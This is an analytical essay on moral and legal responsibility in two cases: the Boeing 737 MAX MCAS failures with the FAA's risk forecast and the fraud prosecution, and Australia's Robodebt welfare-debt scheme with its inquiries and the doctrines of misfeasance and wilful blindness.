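The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor stuck at a high reading, MCAS would push the nose down in level flight, and could do so repeatedly while the reading stayed high. Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a US Air Force refuelling tanker. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power, and a pilot could override it by pulling back on the control column.

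The first version of MCAS for the 737 MAX looked fairly harmless. It could act only when the aircraft was also pulling a high g-force, which gave some protection against a faulty sensor, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, test pilots found that it handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds, dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser has to move further at low speed because the air exerts less force on it. But the higher limit also meant that a single faulty sensor could move the stabiliser much further in the minutes after take-off.

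Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis after the change. In a presentation to the FAA in December 2018, it acknowledged that its engineers had identified false data from one sensor as a possible failure but had not analysed it, "per Engineering judgment". The engineers' hazard table still gave the old limits. They had also assumed that repeated false activations would be no worse than a single one. Boeing nevertheless concluded that it had broken no rule, and the FAA agreed in early 2019.

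Some engineers had asked the right questions about MCAS. In December 2015 a Boeing employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf wrote, "Are we vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". In June 2016 another asked what would happen if the sensor data were faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. That month an engineer also asked whether repeated activations were a safety issue. A colleague thought they were not, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could gradually end up with the stabiliser far out of position. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times as the crew fought it.

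### Four seconds or ten

Boeing responded to the charge that one sensor could bring down the aircraft by saying that the crew would intervene. In November 2018, a company official told American Airlines pilots that the "function and trained pilot are part of the system", so he did not consider a failed sensor a single point of failure. Pilots already had a drill for a runaway stabiliser, which ends with switching off the electric motor that moves it. In its guidance, the FAA expected them to recognise the problem and react within four seconds.

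In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, along with a typical reaction time of about four seconds. It could find no record of telling the FAA. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, said he learned of the test only in 2020 but had always known that a runaway stabiliser would be catastrophic if pilots didn't intervene.

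Teal's reply leaves out how often pilots would fail. One slow response can't establish that rate, but it is a good reason to measure it. By the arithmetic used for the Therac-25, about 300 crews in a row would have to succeed to give 95 percent confidence that at most one crew in 100 would fail.

The test may also have been too easy. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, noted in September 2019 that Boeing had simulated the stabiliser's movement without the other effects of a failed sensor. In the real accidents, the control column shook and several warnings appeared at once, so the fault that required the pilots to intervene also made it harder for them to do so. An independent circuit on the Therac-25, by contrast, would have worked equally well whatever the software was doing.

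### Fifteen crashes in thirty years

On November 7, 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling airlines to make sure pilots knew the runaway-stabiliser procedure. It left out MCAS, which Boeing described to airlines three days later. On December 3, the agency's analysts completed a forecast using the standard Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology.

A forecast of this kind multiplies the number of times a fault is expected to occur, across all the aircraft and their years of service, by the chance that each occurrence will cause a crash. According to FlightGlobal, the analysts assumed that 4,800 of the aircraft would eventually fly and that 1 percent of crews would fail to follow the directive. If nobody changed MCAS, they expected just over 15 fatal crashes over an estimated 30-year life, or about one every two years, and more than 2,900 deaths. They assumed that everyone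 on board would die, and added five deaths on the ground for every 100 in the air.

The figures also imply a rate of false sensor readings. If only the crew's response could prevent a false reading from causing a crash, and crews failed 1 percent of the time, 15 crashes would mean about 1,500 false readings. Over 30 years and 4,800 aircraft, that is one false reading for every 96 years an aircraft is in service.

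An FAA review board in Seattle considered the forecast on December 11, and the agency let the aircraft keep flying. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387.

Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, revealed the forecast at a hearing a year later and accused the FAA of having "rolled the dice". According to Aerospace America (2019), Steve Dickson, who had become head of the agency after the crashes, replied that the emergency directive had been sufficient and that "immediate aggressive action was being taken". He also said the forecast was meant to help decide how soon Boeing had to fix MCAS. Boeing said its own analysis had agreed with the FAA's.

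Dickson had a point. The forecast of 15 crashes assumed 30 years without a repair, but the FAA expected a repair by July 2019, so the relevant risk was of a crash in the next seven months. A rough calculation, assuming an average of 400 aircraft in service and the sensor failure rate implied above, shows how much that risk depended on the crews.

| Crews who fail to cope | Expected crashes before the repair | Chance of at least one |
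|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.024 | 2.4% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.24 | 22% |
| 1 in 2 | 1.2 | 70% |

On the FAA's assumption, the chance of another crash before the repair was about one in 40. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, the forecast comes to one crash in about 29 million hours, far more often than the one in a billion hours the agency usually accepts for a catastrophic failure in a new design. But regulators often let aircraft with a newly discovered defect fly for a limited time, because grounding a fleet is costly and each passenger's extra risk may be very small. A passenger on a two-hour flight would have faced an added risk of about one in 14 million. The FAA could reasonably have defended that risk to her, much as Agatha could defend her tunnel to each worker.

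The emergency directive can't count as a further precaution, though, because the analysts had already allowed for it. They expected one crew in 100 to fail even after reading it. The decision depended on that assumption, which had very little evidence behind it. Two crews were known to have met the fault by then. One died on flight 610. The other had flown the same aircraft the evening before and landed safely with the help of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. Neither had seen the directive, so the FAA could hope that later crews would do better, but it had no good reason to expect 99 in 100 to succeed. Anyone who worked through the table's second row would have seen that a modest error about pilots raised a small risk to more than one in five.

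The sensor estimate seems to have been about right. At one false reading per 96 aircraft-years, the fleet should have had about one between the two crashes, and at least one occurred, on flight 302. A single event can't disprove a 1 percent failure rate, but this one suggests that Boeing gave the simulator test much too little weight.

The analysts didn't have that test result, so they were at worst negligent in accepting the 1 percent figure. Boeing had the result on file when it endorsed the same conclusion. The FAA's statistical knowledge that crashes would happen didn't by itself make anyone culpable, just as the tunnel builder's expectation of accidents didn't. Boeing was at fault because it let others rely on a reassuring number despite having evidence against it.

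### When is a person an acceptable backup?

Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told investigators that MCAS's reliance on one sensor had not alarmed him because "pilots are part of the system". Aircraft designers can reasonably rely on pilots to handle some failures. If an engine fails during take-off, they expect the pilots to keep the aircraft straight and climb away, and nobody calls the engine's maker reckless for that. But pilots know that engines fail, and airlines make them practise the response in simulators until they can do it reliably.

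Boeing had commercial reasons not to disclose MCAS or have pilots practise with it. It had promised to keep the differences from the previous 737 small enough for pilots to learn from a computer-based course, without a simulator session. In June 2013 employees recorded their concern that presenting MCAS as new would bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moves the stabiliser automatically. On March 30, 2016, a few hours after managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight manual. The FAA official who agreed didn't know that MCAS had been made more powerful.

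Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, defended leaving MCAS out of the manual by saying that manuals should tell pilots what they need to fly the aircraft, without burdening them with how each system works. The drill for a runaway stabiliser is the same whatever the cause, and a longer manual isn't always better. But pilots have to recognise a problem before they can apply the drill for it. Indonesian investigators thought a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake it for Speed Trim and not realise anything was wrong.

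Boeing was in effect relying on pilots to catch a new failure while assuring airlines that pilots had nothing important to learn. That could work only if the new failure looked like one pilots already knew, and Boeing's own test pilot had shown that it might not. A designer who depends on a person must find out how often that person will fail in realistic conditions, just as she would for a valve. She must also make sure the person knows about the job.

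If she has done this, relying on a human does reduce her responsibility, because it makes the system safer. Otherwise, it mainly changes who gets the blame. When an automated system fails, the blame can fall on an operator who had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision. After the Lion Air crash, officials at Boeing and the FAA concentrated on what the pilots had done wrong. The pilots may well have made mistakes, but the FAA had assumed that one crew in 100 would make them. A designer who seeks approval using a predicted rate of error can't later dismiss those errors as somebody else's fault.

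### Who knew enough to be responsible?

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that different people held different parts of the necessary information, so it is hard to name one person who understood the whole danger.

| Who | Knew or believed | Did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Test pilot and engineers, 2012 | A slow reaction could be catastrophic | How far Boeing would later extend MCAS |
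| Boeing certification employee, 2015 | MCAS might depend on one sensor | Whether the software checked the reading |
| Boeing engineer, June 2016 | Faulty data would shut MCAS down | That this was false |
| Michael Teal, who approved the 2016 redesign | MCAS would work at lower speeds | That it used one sensor and could activate repeatedly |
| FAA official, March 2016 | Boeing wanted MCAS out of the manual | That Boeing had just made it more powerful |
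| Ali Bahrami, after the Lion Air crash | Pilots were the backup | The details of the FAA's forecast, or the simulator test |

The FAA was poorly placed to combine what different people knew about MCAS. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, and information about MCAS reached separate groups within the agency. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a special review. The panel thought this review would likely have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the control surface pilots use to raise the nose.

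The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 paper on the moral responsibility of public officials. When many people contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson argued for judging each person by what she contributed and by what she knew or should have known, including how the organisation tended to go wrong. He rejected holding whoever is at the top responsible for everything, even for what subordinates concealed, or blaming the organisation as a whole, which leaves nobody in particular to answer for the result.

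Thompson's approach distinguishes among individual Boeing employees. The employee who asked about the single sensor did better than the colleague who wrongly said that faulty data would shut MCAS down, though to judge her fully we would need to know whether she had a duty to keep objecting. The employees who planned to play down MCAS in 2013 were trying to save training costs on a much weaker version of MCAS and probably had no idea that it could kill anyone, but they made people outside the company less likely to ask whether it could.

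Davis (2010) argues in *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces* that engineers too readily accept complexity as an excuse. He considers seven arguments that technology makes it impossible to hold them responsible, including those from many hands and from individual ignorance. In his view, all seven rest on the mistaken assumption that the facts of a situation settle who is responsible. People can also *take* responsibility by accepting an office or a set of tasks, or by joining a profession that has made promises to the public. Someone who does so may have to explain a failure or make up for it, even if she neither caused nor foresaw it.

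Michael Teal, the MAX's chief engineer, told investigators that "my job is to ensure that the airplane meets all of its requirements", and Boeing required that MCAS not interfere with recovery from a dive. He had accepted responsibility for that result, and he is still answerable for it even though he didn't know that MCAS relied on a single sensor. A chief engineer can't inspect every line of code, but before approving a change to software that moves the tail, he can ask which sensors it uses.

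Davis distinguishes nine senses of responsibility, but his argument shows who must answer better than it shows how much blame they deserve. An engineer may also promise more than she can deliver. If no one person can understand a system well enough to vouch for it, having someone sign for it does little to protect passengers. In later work, Thompson proposed making particular people responsible in advance for overseeing how an organisation reaches its decisions. At Boeing, such a person might have noticed that nobody had reconsidered the 2012 test after the 2016 redesign.

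American courts have sometimes combined employees' knowledge and attributed the total to their employer. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than that amount, and the bank did not report the withdrawals as the law required. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew whatever its employees knew between them, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and another knew a different part, the bank knew both. The appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that a company should not escape the law by dividing up its work.

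This doctrine of collective knowledge is controversial. In 2010 another federal appeals court, hearing a fraud case against the contractor SAIC, refused to combine innocent knowledge held by different employees into a guilty state of mind. English law had been stricter still, requiring prosecutors to prove manslaughter against a sufficiently senior individual before they could convict a company. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left port with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The manslaughter case against its operator collapsed because prosecutors couldn't meet that requirement. Parliament later created a separate offence of corporate manslaughter. It applies when the way a company manages its activities causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and senior management played a substantial part in the breach.

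By mid-2016, people at Boeing collectively knew about the single sensor, the larger movements, the repeated activations and the ten-second reaction. An engineer who knew all four facts would have seen a serious danger, but this doesn't show that anyone drew that conclusion. For the period before the Lion Air crash, the evidence therefore supports a charge of corporate negligence better than one of recklessness. The negligence was severe because Boeing had deliberately kept attention away from the dangerous system.

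Scattered knowledge was a much weaker excuse after the first crash. Boeing knew by then what a faulty sensor could do, and its December 2018 presentation brought together most of the gaps in its analysis. Whether Boeing was reckless to keep delivering aircraft depends largely on whether it had good reason to believe that crews would now cope with a sensor failure.

### A prosecution for fraud

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. According to a federal appeals court ruling, *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (5th Cir. 2026), prosecutors alleged that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about the changes to MCAS. Boeing accepted responsibility for the employees' acts and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. In return, prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing complied.

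The only individual to stand trial was Forkner, the technical pilot. In 2016 he found in a simulator that MCAS operated at lower speeds than he had thought, and he wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors said that he then concealed the change. His lawyers replied that Boeing's engineers had never properly told him about it and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him of wire fraud in less than two hours. Boeing's admission in its own case still stood, but the verdict left no individual convicted over the two crashes.

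A homicide case would have been much harder to bring than the fraud case, which required only an employee who had deceived the FAA. There is no general federal crime of homicide, and the manslaughter statute mainly covers deaths on federal territory or on American ships and aircraft, while these were foreign aircraft that crashed abroad. Prosecutors would also have had to prove that Boeing's conduct caused the deaths, even though pilots and maintenance played a part. Because a company is ordinarily guilty under federal law only if an employee committed the crime on its behalf, they would have needed at least one employee who was grossly negligent or worse about the passengers' lives, and the relevant knowledge was divided among many people.

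The FAA's approval of the aircraft would have helped Boeing in a homicide trial, since the agency had found no violation of its rules. In the fraud case, the approval was part of the charge, because Boeing had obtained it with misleading information. But that charge concerned Boeing's honesty towards the regulator, so a court could decide it without considering whether one sensor was enough or whether anyone should have grounded the aircraft in December 2018. The Fifth Circuit attributed the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS, which fits a case about withheld information but omits the system's design.

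Because the charge was conspiracy to defraud the government, the Justice Department mistakenly believed that the people who died in the crashes were not legally victims, and it negotiated the 2021 agreement without consulting their families. In October 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that the people killed were victims, because the conspiracy had directly led to their deaths.

The Department of Justice's official record of the case, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, covers what followed. In May 2024, four months after a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight, prosecutors told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the deal that December. He objected to the role of diversity in choosing an independent monitor and to the court's small role in overseeing the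 monitor. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute and asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge.

The Standard's *US judge approves Trump administrations decision to drop Boeing criminal case* reports that under the deal, Boeing would put another $444.5 million into a fund for the victims' families, pay a $243.6 million fine and spend more than $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, although FlightGlobal reports that he agreed with the families that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". He held that he could not refuse merely because he disagreed with the prosecutors.

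According to Fortune (2025), the government mainly argued that a jury might acquit Boeing and spare it any further punishment. Forkner's acquittal made that a reasonable fear. The families were also divided. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court* reports that Boeing's lawyer said more than 60 supported the deal.

The families who opposed the new agreement lost their appeal in March 2026. The appeals court held that Boeing's breach had ended the 2021 agreement, leaving nothing to challenge, and that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately about the new one. It said it had no jurisdiction to review whether dropping the charge was in the public interest. The families' lawyer complained in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the same court had called their challenge to the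 first agreement premature in 2023 and now called it too late. The court refused a rehearing in May. In September, Ryan reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (2026) that the fund was about to start paying the estates of the 346 victims, in equal shares of about $1.28 million.

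## Robodebt: a calculation that had to produce false debts

Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, which became known as Robodebt, ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It did harm while working as its designers intended, unlike the software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which did harm only when a sensor gave a false reading. Robodebt's designers had chosen a calculation that gives wrong results for people whose earnings vary during the year, and government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that the calculation might be unlawful. Three inquiries and a long lawsuit have since examined who knew this, who should have known it, and whether anyone preferred not to find out.

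### Twenty-six equal fortnights

Australian unemployment and similar benefits depend on the recipient's earnings in each fortnight, which recipients report themselves. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, wanted to use tax records to catch people who had reported too little, but it had only annual totals. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report of a federal investigation into six people involved in the scheme, describes the method. The department divided a person's annual income by 26 and compared the result with what she had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, it asked her to show that she hadn't under-reported, and it demanded repayment if she didn't.

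Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the tax year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other half, truthfully reporting that she earns nothing. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
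| Earnings per fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | A$0 | A$450 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

If someone's income varies from fortnight to fortnight, she earns less than her average in some fortnights, and her honest reports for those fortnights look like understatements. This creates a false debt if she was claiming benefits at the time and the difference is large enough to change her payment. People mostly claim benefits when they are earning little, so averaging tended to go wrong in the fortnights when they were claiming.

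Averaging can create a false debt even for someone who claims benefits all year. Under the same rule, a casual worker who earns A$1,600 one fortnight and nothing the next is entitled to A$500 in each of 13 idle fortnights, or A$6,500 in total. Averaging treats her as earning A$800 every fortnight, which would entitle her to A$150 in each of the 26 fortnights, or A$3,900 in total. She appears to owe A$2,600, even after a credit for the fortnights in which averaging understates her earnings. If her income varies less, the error can be in her favour, but the scheme's purpose was to find overpayments.

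The tax record could not show who had cheated. The first woman's annual total would be A$26,000 whether she had earned it all before losing her job or had secretly earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year. The total gave the department a reason to ask about her earnings, but no evidence of when she had earned the money.

The department nevertheless treated her silence as confirmation. She might never have received the letter if she had moved house, and she might need payslips from as far back as the 2010–11 tax year to clear herself. In the pilot, 60 percent of people didn't respond. The department could then take the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

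Before Robodebt, staff usually looked for information from recipients and their employers, and used averaging only as a last resort. They could investigate fewer than 30,000 cases a year. The new scheme called for about 867,000 in three years, and its forecast savings of A$1.2 billion depended on applying averages to people who didn't reply. Unlike the water heater company, which gained nothing when a customer was burned, the government gained money from every false debt it collected. This doesn't show that anyone wanted the debts to be false, but it meant that errors in the department's favour looked like success.

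*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved the final settlement, records that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people did owe money when the department recalculated their debts properly, so although all the debts calculated by averaging income were unlawful, not all were false.

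A designer of this scheme could not tell each person that their own risk was small, as the tunnel builder Agatha did to defend her project. The woman in the example was certain to be given a false debt if she failed to reply. People like her were also easy to foresee, because anyone who moves in or out of work during the year has uneven earnings.

### Warnings about the law

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit law and policy, advised that the law required officials to consider actual fortnightly income, so averaging might not comply. Policy staff added that a debt calculated this way might be wrong. In February 2015, Human Services officials told ministers in a written brief that the scheme would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed the brief on February 20. Within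 two weeks, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging. They wrote that the method of assessing income would not change and that no legislation was necessary. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on March 25.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard challenges to government decisions, rejected averaging as a basis for debts in many cases. After one such ruling in March 2017, Human Services recorded in a summary that there were no grounds for an appeal, but it kept using the method. An official at Social Services misled the office of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about the government, and in April the Ombudsman found that the scheme complied with the law. The government abandoned averaging only after the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that it was unlawful.

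New legislation might have made the debts lawful, but the woman in the example still would not have under-reported her income.

### Misfeasance in public office

In November 2019 lawyers began a class action claiming that the government had been negligent and had unjustly enriched itself. It ended with a settlement of about A$112 million, which Justice Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia approved in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). He wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but that he had seen little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful, and he said that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

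A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. In 2024 two claimants sought to reopen the settlement and sue for misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that only public officials can commit.

Beach lists what a claimant must prove. A public officer, purporting to carry out official duties, must have exceeded their legal power and harmed the claimant by doing so. The officer must have known that the act was unlawful or been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The officer must also have intended the harm, known that it was likely, or been consciously and recklessly indifferent to the risk of it.

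To commit the tort, an official must have the required attitude to both unlawfulness and harm. An official who knows that a demand has no legal basis may lack the required attitude to harm if they believe that everyone who receives it owes the money. An official who honestly thinks the law allows the demands lacks the required attitude to unlawfulness, even if they know that the demands will impoverish innocent people. An official who carelessly never thinks about the law does not commit the tort either.

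The claimants accused five senior officials of misfeasance but sued only the Commonwealth, as the officials' employer. In 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation. According to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 people have registered for a share. The agreement also covers people who became mentally ill after a death that a Robodebt had materially contributed to.

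The New Daily (2025) reported that the claimants' lawyers had planned to put the inquiry's "damning evidence" before a court, but the settlement made this unnecessary. Beach only had to decide whether the settlement was a fair and reasonable compromise. He said that a trial would mainly have concerned what to infer about the states of mind of individual public servants. He thought it would have been easy to hold the Commonwealth responsible for their conduct, and that the case was stronger for the period from 2017, when the problems were well known. He wrote that the scheme's authors had acted in "contumelious disregard of individual rights", but he did not find that any particular official had committed the tort, and no court now has to decide the question.

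### Three inquiries, different standards

The royal commission reported in July 2023. In a sealed chapter, it referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its conclusions in March 2026.

| Person and position | Royal commission, 2023 | National Anti-Corruption Commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, manager, Human Services | Deliberately misled Cabinet | Seriously corrupt: misled Social Services |
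| Serena Wilson, deputy head, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Seriously corrupt: misled the Ombudsman |
| Catherine Halbert, official, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Not corrupt |
| Annette Musolino, chief lawyer, Human Services | Dishonestly withheld and overstated legal advice | Not corrupt |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent | Not corrupt |
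| Scott Morrison, minister | Allowed Cabinet to be misled by not making an obvious inquiry | Not corrupt |

Between these inquiries, the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of government employees, found that officials had breached their code of conduct. In 2024 it found that Campbell had caused averaging to resume in August 2017 when she "knew, or ought to have known" that the resulting debts might be inaccurate. It did not uphold the allegations that she had misled Cabinet or ordered staff to stop preparing legal advice. The New Daily (2024) counted 12 breaches by Campbell, including a failure to seek legal advice, and 13 by her successor, Renée Leon. ACOSS, an anti-poverty organisation, put the total at 97 breaches by 12 people.

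"Knew, or ought to have known" covers two levels of fault. An official who restarted averaging may have been reckless if she knew that the debts might be wrong, and was negligent if she only ought to have known. The inquiry didn't have to choose, because either would breach a duty to act with care and diligence. Its finding is therefore compatible with the later conclusion that Campbell was not corrupt, since corruption required dishonesty or a breach of public trust. The National Anti-Corruption Commission agreed that there had been serious maladministration but said that such maladministration is often not corruption.

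The disagreement about Cabinet is harder to explain by different standards. The royal commission thought it implausible that someone with Campbell's experience had missed the change between the February document and the proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that she had missed it. She was running a department of 34,000 people, had delegated the scheme to a deputy, and was checking the costs of dozens of budget proposals. The head of Social Services had missed the change too, although checking the law was his department's job.

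The evidence against Withnell was stronger because he had made a false statement. On February 27, 2015, he told two officials at Social Services that the revised scheme would not use averaging. He later said he had expected staff to investigate each case first and average only as a last resort. But he knew the department couldn't investigate so many cases, and he had edited a briefing about the pilot that described debts raised against people who hadn't replied.

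Even so, the National Anti-Corruption Commission was not satisfied that he had meant to mislead Cabinet about the need for legislation. His colleagues sincerely thought that automatic averaging was no different in principle from the old practice of averaging as a last resort, and they might have persuaded him by late February. He could have lied about the method while believing it was lawful. In a misfeasance trial, proof of the lie would not by itself have shown whether he believed that.

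Neither Withnell nor Wilson faces prosecution. Witnesses at the hearings had to answer questions, so prosecutors could not use key admissions against them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission judged the remaining evidence insufficient for a criminal case.

### When not asking is as bad as knowing

According to the royal commission, Morrison "chose not to inquire". The commission also raised the question of whether he did so dishonestly, which would have been close to wilful blindness. Many courts treat wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. In the legal scholar Glanville Williams's classic account, quoted in *The Ostrich Instruction* (Robbins, 1990), the wilfully blind person suspects a fact and realises that it is probable, but avoids final confirmation so that he can later deny having known.

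It isn't obvious why he should be as blameworthy as someone who knows, since he only suspects, and acting despite a suspicion is normally just reckless. In *The Point of Mens Rea*, Yaffe (2018) bases an answer on what people's choices reveal about how much they care about others.

Let *s* be the weight an official gives to other people's interests compared with her own. It is 1 if she cares about both equally and 0 if she doesn't care about other people's at all. Launching a scheme would bring her a benefit *B*, and she thinks there is a probability *p* that it would do other people harm *H*. If she launches it, the benefit must outweigh the expected harm as she weighs it, so *B* > *s* × *p* × *H*. To give her the benefit of the doubt, we assume that *s* is the highest value consistent with her choice.

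If she knows that the harm will follow, *p* is 1, so *s* must be below *B/H*. If she merely suspects it and has no way to check, *s* need only be below the higher limit of *B/(pH)*, so her conduct is weaker evidence of indifference.

Now suppose that she could check at no cost, that the check is perfectly reliable, and that she would cancel the scheme if she learned that it was harmful. If she checks, she has a probability of 1 − *p* of keeping the benefit, and she causes no harm. If she prefers not to check, then

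*B* − *spH* > (1 − *p*)*B*,

which simplifies to *s* < *B/H*. This is the same limit as for the official who knows. Checking could cost her the benefit only if the scheme was harmful, so by refusing to check she shows that she wants the benefit even in that case.

| What the official does | Limit on *s* | If *B* = 1, *H* = 100 and *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Acts, knowing of the harm | *B/H* | 0.01 |
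| Acts on a suspicion she can't check | *B/(pH)* | 0.05 |
| Refuses a free check, then acts | *B/H* | 0.01 |
| Refuses a check that costs her *Q* = 0.5, then acts | *B/H* + *Q/(pH)* | 0.035 |

The result assumes that the legal review is free and does not reject harmless schemes. An official who thinks that lawyers are too ready to call things illegal has an innocent reason to avoid the review, because it might stop her from doing something useful. If a quarter of harmless schemes would fail the review, the limit in the example rises from 0.01 to 0.02. A review that sometimes missed real problems would give her no such reason, and Yaffe shows that refusing it would be just as revealing as refusing a perfect one.

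Alexander Sarch, a legal philosopher, offers a different explanation in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019). He thinks someone who suspects that her act will harm others has a duty to make reasonable inquiries. If she acts without making them, she is to blame both for breaching that duty and for taking the risk, and together these can make her as culpable as someone who knew, though not always. He argues in *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014) that many courts use a version of the doctrine that covers too many people. For example, a doctor who avoids asking about a patient's affairs because she must respect his privacy may breach no duty.

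Yaffe replies that his argument needs no duty to inquire. Sarch objects that Yaffe is also adding two things together, because the official must both refuse to check and go on to act. He adds that Yaffe's model makes people look better when they have more to gain. Under the model, an arsonist who kills for A$2,000 seems to care more about his victim than one who kills for A$1,000, though few would blame him less. The same problem arises for an official who avoids bad news because a bigger promotion is at stake.

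Sarch's account is easier to apply to an office, because we can often establish what someone had a duty to ask but can only guess how much she valued her career. Yaffe's is useful for finding out why she didn't ask. Both require that the person suspected something, which separates the wilfully blind from the Therac-25 programmer, who apparently had no idea that his code contained a fatal fault.

### "Not scare the horses"

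The clearest decision not to seek legal advice came in January 2017, when newspapers were questioning whether Robodebt was legal. Malisa Golightly, the deputy head of Human Services who ran the scheme, emailed Musolino, the chief lawyer. Golightly wanted some advice ready but doubted that the department needed a formal outside opinion yet. She wanted to "not scare the horses", and didn't want to seem concerned "when we are not". Musolino replied that nobody had ever obtained legal advice on the whole process. She recommended a full review to another deputy head, but Golightly decided against it.

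The evidence doesn't quite establish that this was wilful blindness, though it looks like it. Golightly was not one of the six people referred for investigation. Many witnesses told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that she bullied her staff, but several credible ones said she was honest, and the Commission concluded that she had apparently believed the scheme was lawful. Musolino thought Golightly was worried that the minister would learn of the review and doubt her earlier assurances. That embarrassment would have followed even if the lawyers had approved the scheme, so it was a drawback of asking at all, like *Q* in the table. If Golightly was afraid of what the lawyers would say, her decision was much worse.

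Musolino could have pressed harder. She said she would have if she had thought there was a real problem, though she would not have been brave enough to confront Golightly directly. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that she had given honest advice to someone with the authority to act on it. It also noted that in June 2018 she suggested inviting the Ombudsman to examine the scheme again, which would have been strange if she was trying to hide its illegality.

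Many officials failed to ask questions, though they had no plan to stay ignorant. The Australian Public Service Commission described a small number of public servants as "lacking courage and curiosity to challenge assumptions". Sarch thinks the law overlooks a serious form of this fault. In his book chapter *Iterated Reckless Ignorance as a Substitute for Knowledge*, he argues that people's repeated failure to look into their suspicions can sometimes substitute for knowledge, even if they never intended to remain ignorant.

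That idea fits the period after January 2017, when tribunal rulings, press reports and academic criticism repeatedly gave the department reason to get independent advice. But it applies only to a person who kept having the suspicion and failing to act on it. The department's omissions involved several people, and adding them together would raise the same difficulty as combining what different people at Boeing knew.

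### Relying on someone else's answer

Almost everyone involved said they had relied on somebody else. This is often a good excuse, because no minister or manager can check everything. It holds if the adviser was competent to answer the question and had the relevant facts, and if the person relying on the advice had no particular reason to doubt it and had not pushed for the answer they wanted. The royal commission found that pressure had influenced the Social Services lawyer who wrote a favourable opinion in 2017. Anyone who applied that pressure could hardly cite the opinion in their defence.

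Morrison's responsibility depends on whether he had reason to doubt the advice. The royal commission emphasised that he knew the scheme would use averaging and had read a few weeks earlier that this required legislation. The Cabinet proposal reversed that position without explanation, so the commission considered that he was obliged to ask why.

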